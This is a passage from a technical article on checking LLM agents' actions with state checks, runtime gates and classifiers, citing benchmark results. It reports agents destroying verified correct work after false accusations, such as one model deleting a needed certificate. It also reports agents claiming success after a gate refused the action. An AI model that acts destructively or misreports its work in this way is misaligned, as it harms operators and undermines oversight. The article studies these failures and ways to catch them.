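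If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $30, an agent that refunds $40 without asking still satisfies every clause above. The shop could add a clause requiring an approval record, but it would also have to compare timestamps from two systems to confirm that the approval came before the refund. Only the conversation shows whether the agent followed a rule such as "explain the options before issuing a refund". State checks and transcript checks therefore catch different failures, and a shop with procedural rules needs both.

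### When a check falsely accuses the agent

Runtimes often send a failed check back to the agent so that it can repair its work. If the check was wrong, the agent may damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily agents do such damage. In each of the 365 tasks in its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, the work reaches a verified correct state before a message or a file in the workspace attributes a later problem to it. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the deciding fact is in an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that fact.

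In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that the website needed the certificate for encrypted connections, but deleted it anyway. A program measured the harm by replaying 60 connections to the site, all of which failed without the certificate.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. When stronger models caused damage, they had more often than weaker models first found and cited the evidence for the existing work, so recognising that evidence was not enough to prevent damage.

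Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four runtimes:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Instruction to reverse verified work only on new, checkable evidence | 13.2% |
| Gate that holds destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to have accepted blame or overlooked evidence | 10.8% |

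Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a rule that forbade all changes would have looked ideal. The results don't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real mistake. The accusations came from colleagues, files and project notes, and an automatic checker might be more or less persuasive than those sources.

Even so, the classifier and the probe should be used carefully. If half of the classifier's flags are false and the agent receives each one as "your refund failed", it may issue second refunds to customers who already have their money. A safer message includes evidence the agent can look up, such as "request 7731: approved 4000, ledger shows 40". A suspicion score without such evidence should go to a person.

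### When a gate blocks correct work

A gate that refuses actions doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but its own mistakes take effect directly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared it with gentler methods. In their simulated projects, a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The agent must carry out each eligible step exactly once and repeat one only when told to. These are the shares of ten-step projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a mistake:

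| How the agent receives the state of the project | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses violations | 98% | 95% |

The 98% success rate is due more to the gate than to the agent, because a program that blindly attempted every request would score 99% behind the same gate. The result also depends on an accurate record of the project. Adding an average of 0.8 errors per project to that record reduced success from 98% to 72%, and adding 1.9 reduced it to 41%.

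On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a gate built from the airline's written policy raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the rules it enforced. On PM-Bench, where an agent must recognise from free text when to act, the smaller model did worse with a gate. It scored 0.63 with the conversation alone, 0.72 with a checklist and 0.55 with a gate that enforced another model call's judgement of which actions were due. That gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of them correct.

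Gates can also create false successes. In the project tests, the smaller model replied as though the work was done after 70 of 86 refusals, because the gate didn't notify it of the refusal until the next turn. Notifying it immediately eliminated the problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when failures are frequent and the recorded state is enough to determine whether an action is allowed. For example, a gate can check the recorded state to see whether a lamp has already been refunded, but not whether a customer is asking for a refund.

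### Matching the check to the action

The most important check on an irreversible action has to happen before the action runs, because a later check can only detect the damage. When a change is easy to reverse, looking up the result afterwards is usually enough, and a check that could block the change beforehand would mostly add delays and wrongful refusals. How much the operator can verify depends on where the outcome is visible.

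| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Where the outcome is visible | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Not reliably, once the customer has the money | Stripe's ledger, sometimes after a delay | Gate on amount, payment and approval; full postcondition afterwards, and again if Stripe reports a failure |
| Email to a customer | No | Sent mail | Gate on the recipient and on earlier copies; a person's approval if the content is sensitive |
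| Change to an order's status | Yes | Shop's database | Lookup afterwards |
| Code change | Usually, until it goes live | Test results | Tests the agent can't edit; a person's approval before release |
| Review of many documents | Nothing to undo | Trace | List of unopened files; claims linked to records; a person rereads a sample |
| Advice in a conversation | No | Conversation only | Classifier or judge to select conversations for a person to read |

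The remaining question is whether a check is worth its cost. Let p be the share of runs that are false successes, d the share of those the check catches, and L the average loss that catching one prevents. Let c be the cost of running the check once, F the share of runs it flags, and R the cost of having a person review a flag. The check pays for itself if

p × d × L > c + F × R

With the classifier's τ²-bench figures, p is 0.07, d is 0.72 and F is 0.10. If catching a false success saves the shop $20 and a review costs $3, the left side is about $1.01 per run and the right side about $0.30, so the classifier is worth using where no better evidence exists. If the false-success rate fell to 1% and the shop still reviewed a tenth of its runs, the left side would be at most $0.20, even if the classifier caught every false success, and the reviews would cost more than they saved. A ledger lookup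 costs very little to run and should flag few correct refunds, so it remains worthwhile at much lower false-success rates. The formula assumes that a person reviews the flags. If they go to the agent instead, the right side must also include the cost of any correct work the agent damages in response.
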